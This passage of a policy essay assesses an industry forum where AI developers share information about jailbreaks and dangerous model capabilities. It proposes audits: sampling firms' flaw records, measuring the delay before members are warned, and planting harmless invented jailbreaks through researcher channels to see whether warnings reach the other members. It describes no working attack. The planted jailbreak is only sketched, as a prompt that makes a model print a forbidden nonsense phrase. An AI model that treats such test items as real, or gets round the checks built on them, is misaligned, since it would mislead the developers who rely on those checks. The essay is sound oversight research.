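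Many developers outside the Forum probably can't credibly promise secrecy, or are firms that the members accuse of copying them. The best compromise may be to warn these developers after the members have fixed their own models. The warning would arrive late but reveal little that an attacker could still use against the members.

### Results, and the comparison with ISACs

The Forum publishes no measure of what the exchange achieves. Its best excuse is that attack information must stay secret, because readers could use a published jailbreak immediately, whereas an airline can describe an unstable approach without helping anyone cause one. It could add that ASIAS also keeps its data closed, so outsiders cannot look up a particular airline's landings.

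Both points apply to the contents of shared information, but not to totals. ASIAS keeps its flight records closed but has published how many flights they cover, how many airlines supplied them and which safety measures followed. In medicine, public totals also reveal disappointing results. *Biomarkers in Medicines Development* found that companies had started 36 of the 77 European procedures for biomarkers, and that 20 of those 36 concerned a company's own drug programme. These figures show that companies often wanted help with one product more than a tool for everyone. No comparable information about the Forum's exchange is available, favourable or not.

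Meserole's better argument is that channels should concentrate on "signal rather than volume". If the Forum published only the number of notices, a member could raise its total by sending trivial ones. Counting only serious items, which the new rating scale is meant to identify, would partly avoid this.

Security ISACs may also be a better comparison than aviation and medicine because, like the Forum, they face people who adapt to whatever the defenders learn. They too rely largely on notices that members choose to send, and Meserole describes the Forum's channel as a complement to ISACs. Compared with an ISAC, a private exchange among firms without a regulator taking part looks fairly ordinary. It also looks small, since 19 companies announced the technology sector's centre in 2001.

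The ISAC comparison works well for vulnerabilities and threats but badly for capabilities of concern, where the danger comes from the sender's own product. A bank uses its ISAC to warn other banks about thieves, and rarely has to report that one of its own products is dangerous. A developer with a dangerous model is more like a drug company whose compound has damaged rats' kidneys. It has a commercial reason to stay quiet, and other people will bear much of the harm if it does. The stricter standards of the older safety schemes therefore seem reasonable for capabilities of concern.

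Of the five possible shortfalls, the lack of any published measure is the hardest to excuse, because the members could correct it without a new law, institution or participant. The lack of a completeness check is the next hardest to excuse, though correcting it would require someone from outside to look at the firms' internal records.

### Measures that would reveal no secrets

An auditor could start by counting what members share and what they withhold. Sharing 50 jailbreaks in a year would be impressive if members had found 60, but not if they had found 600. The auditor would therefore draw a random sample from each firm's internal list of flaws, decide which ones the firm should have shared, and check whether it sent notices about them.

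Suppose the auditor finds 30 such flaws at one firm, which sent 21 of them, or 70%. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 83%. If the auditor finds the same numbers at all six firms, the combined total is 126 out of 180, and the range narrows to roughly 63% to 76%. Publishing only the combined figure would be more precise and more discreet, and each firm could still see its own result privately.

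The auditor would need access, but developers have already accepted something similar in the White House accord, which provides for an outside auditor to assess whether a company's safety controls work. A developer that has signed the accord could add its sharing procedures to that auditor's task, though Amazon and Microsoft would have to make their own arrangements. The auditor could sample only written records, so a firm could still hide a flaw by discussing it only by telephone.

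Speed is the second thing to measure. Suppose five notices took 2, 3, 5, 9 and 41 days to reach other members after someone discovered the flaw. The median would be 5 days, even though one notice took 41. The Forum should therefore also publish a measure of the slowest cases, perhaps the time within which members had sent 90% of their notices. The clock would have to start with the first internal record of the flaw. Otherwise a company could spend a month confirming the flaw, and that month would not be counted.

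A fast notice is useless if the recipient ignores it, as Reagan National showed, so members could report what they did with each item. If a firm receives 50 jailbreaks, 20 of which work on its models, and repairs 16, it has acted on 32% of what it received but 80% of what affected it. The second figure is fairer, but it gives lazy firms an incentive to declare that most jailbreaks don't affect them, so the auditor should retry a few of the ones they dismissed.

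The boldest check would use planted test items. If each firm's management agreed, an auditor could report an invented jailbreak through the firm's normal channel for outside researchers, without telling the safety staff. The jailbreak would need to have a harmless effect, such as making the model print a nonsense phrase that its instructions forbid. The auditor would then record whether and when a warning reached the other five members. If the auditor planted two items at each firm in a year and warnings about nine of the twelve reached the other members, the Forum could publish that number without embarrassing any particular firm.

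Planted items could also detect leaks. The Forum's staff could word each firm's copy slightly differently, so that if one version appeared on a public website, they would know which firm it came from. Members might be more careful simply because any item could be a test.

All these figures would need some protection, because with only six firms even a total can reveal which one reported an item. If the Forum reported a single serious biological item in a month when only one member released a new model, readers would guess that the item came from that member. Annual totals would remove most of this risk, and the Forum could merge any category with fewer than, for example, five items into a larger one.

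Capabilities of concern would remain the hardest to check, since no auditor can plant a dangerous ability in a model to see whether its developer reports it. The auditor could instead use the developer's files to compare the date a safety test first produced a worrying result with the date the other members heard about it.
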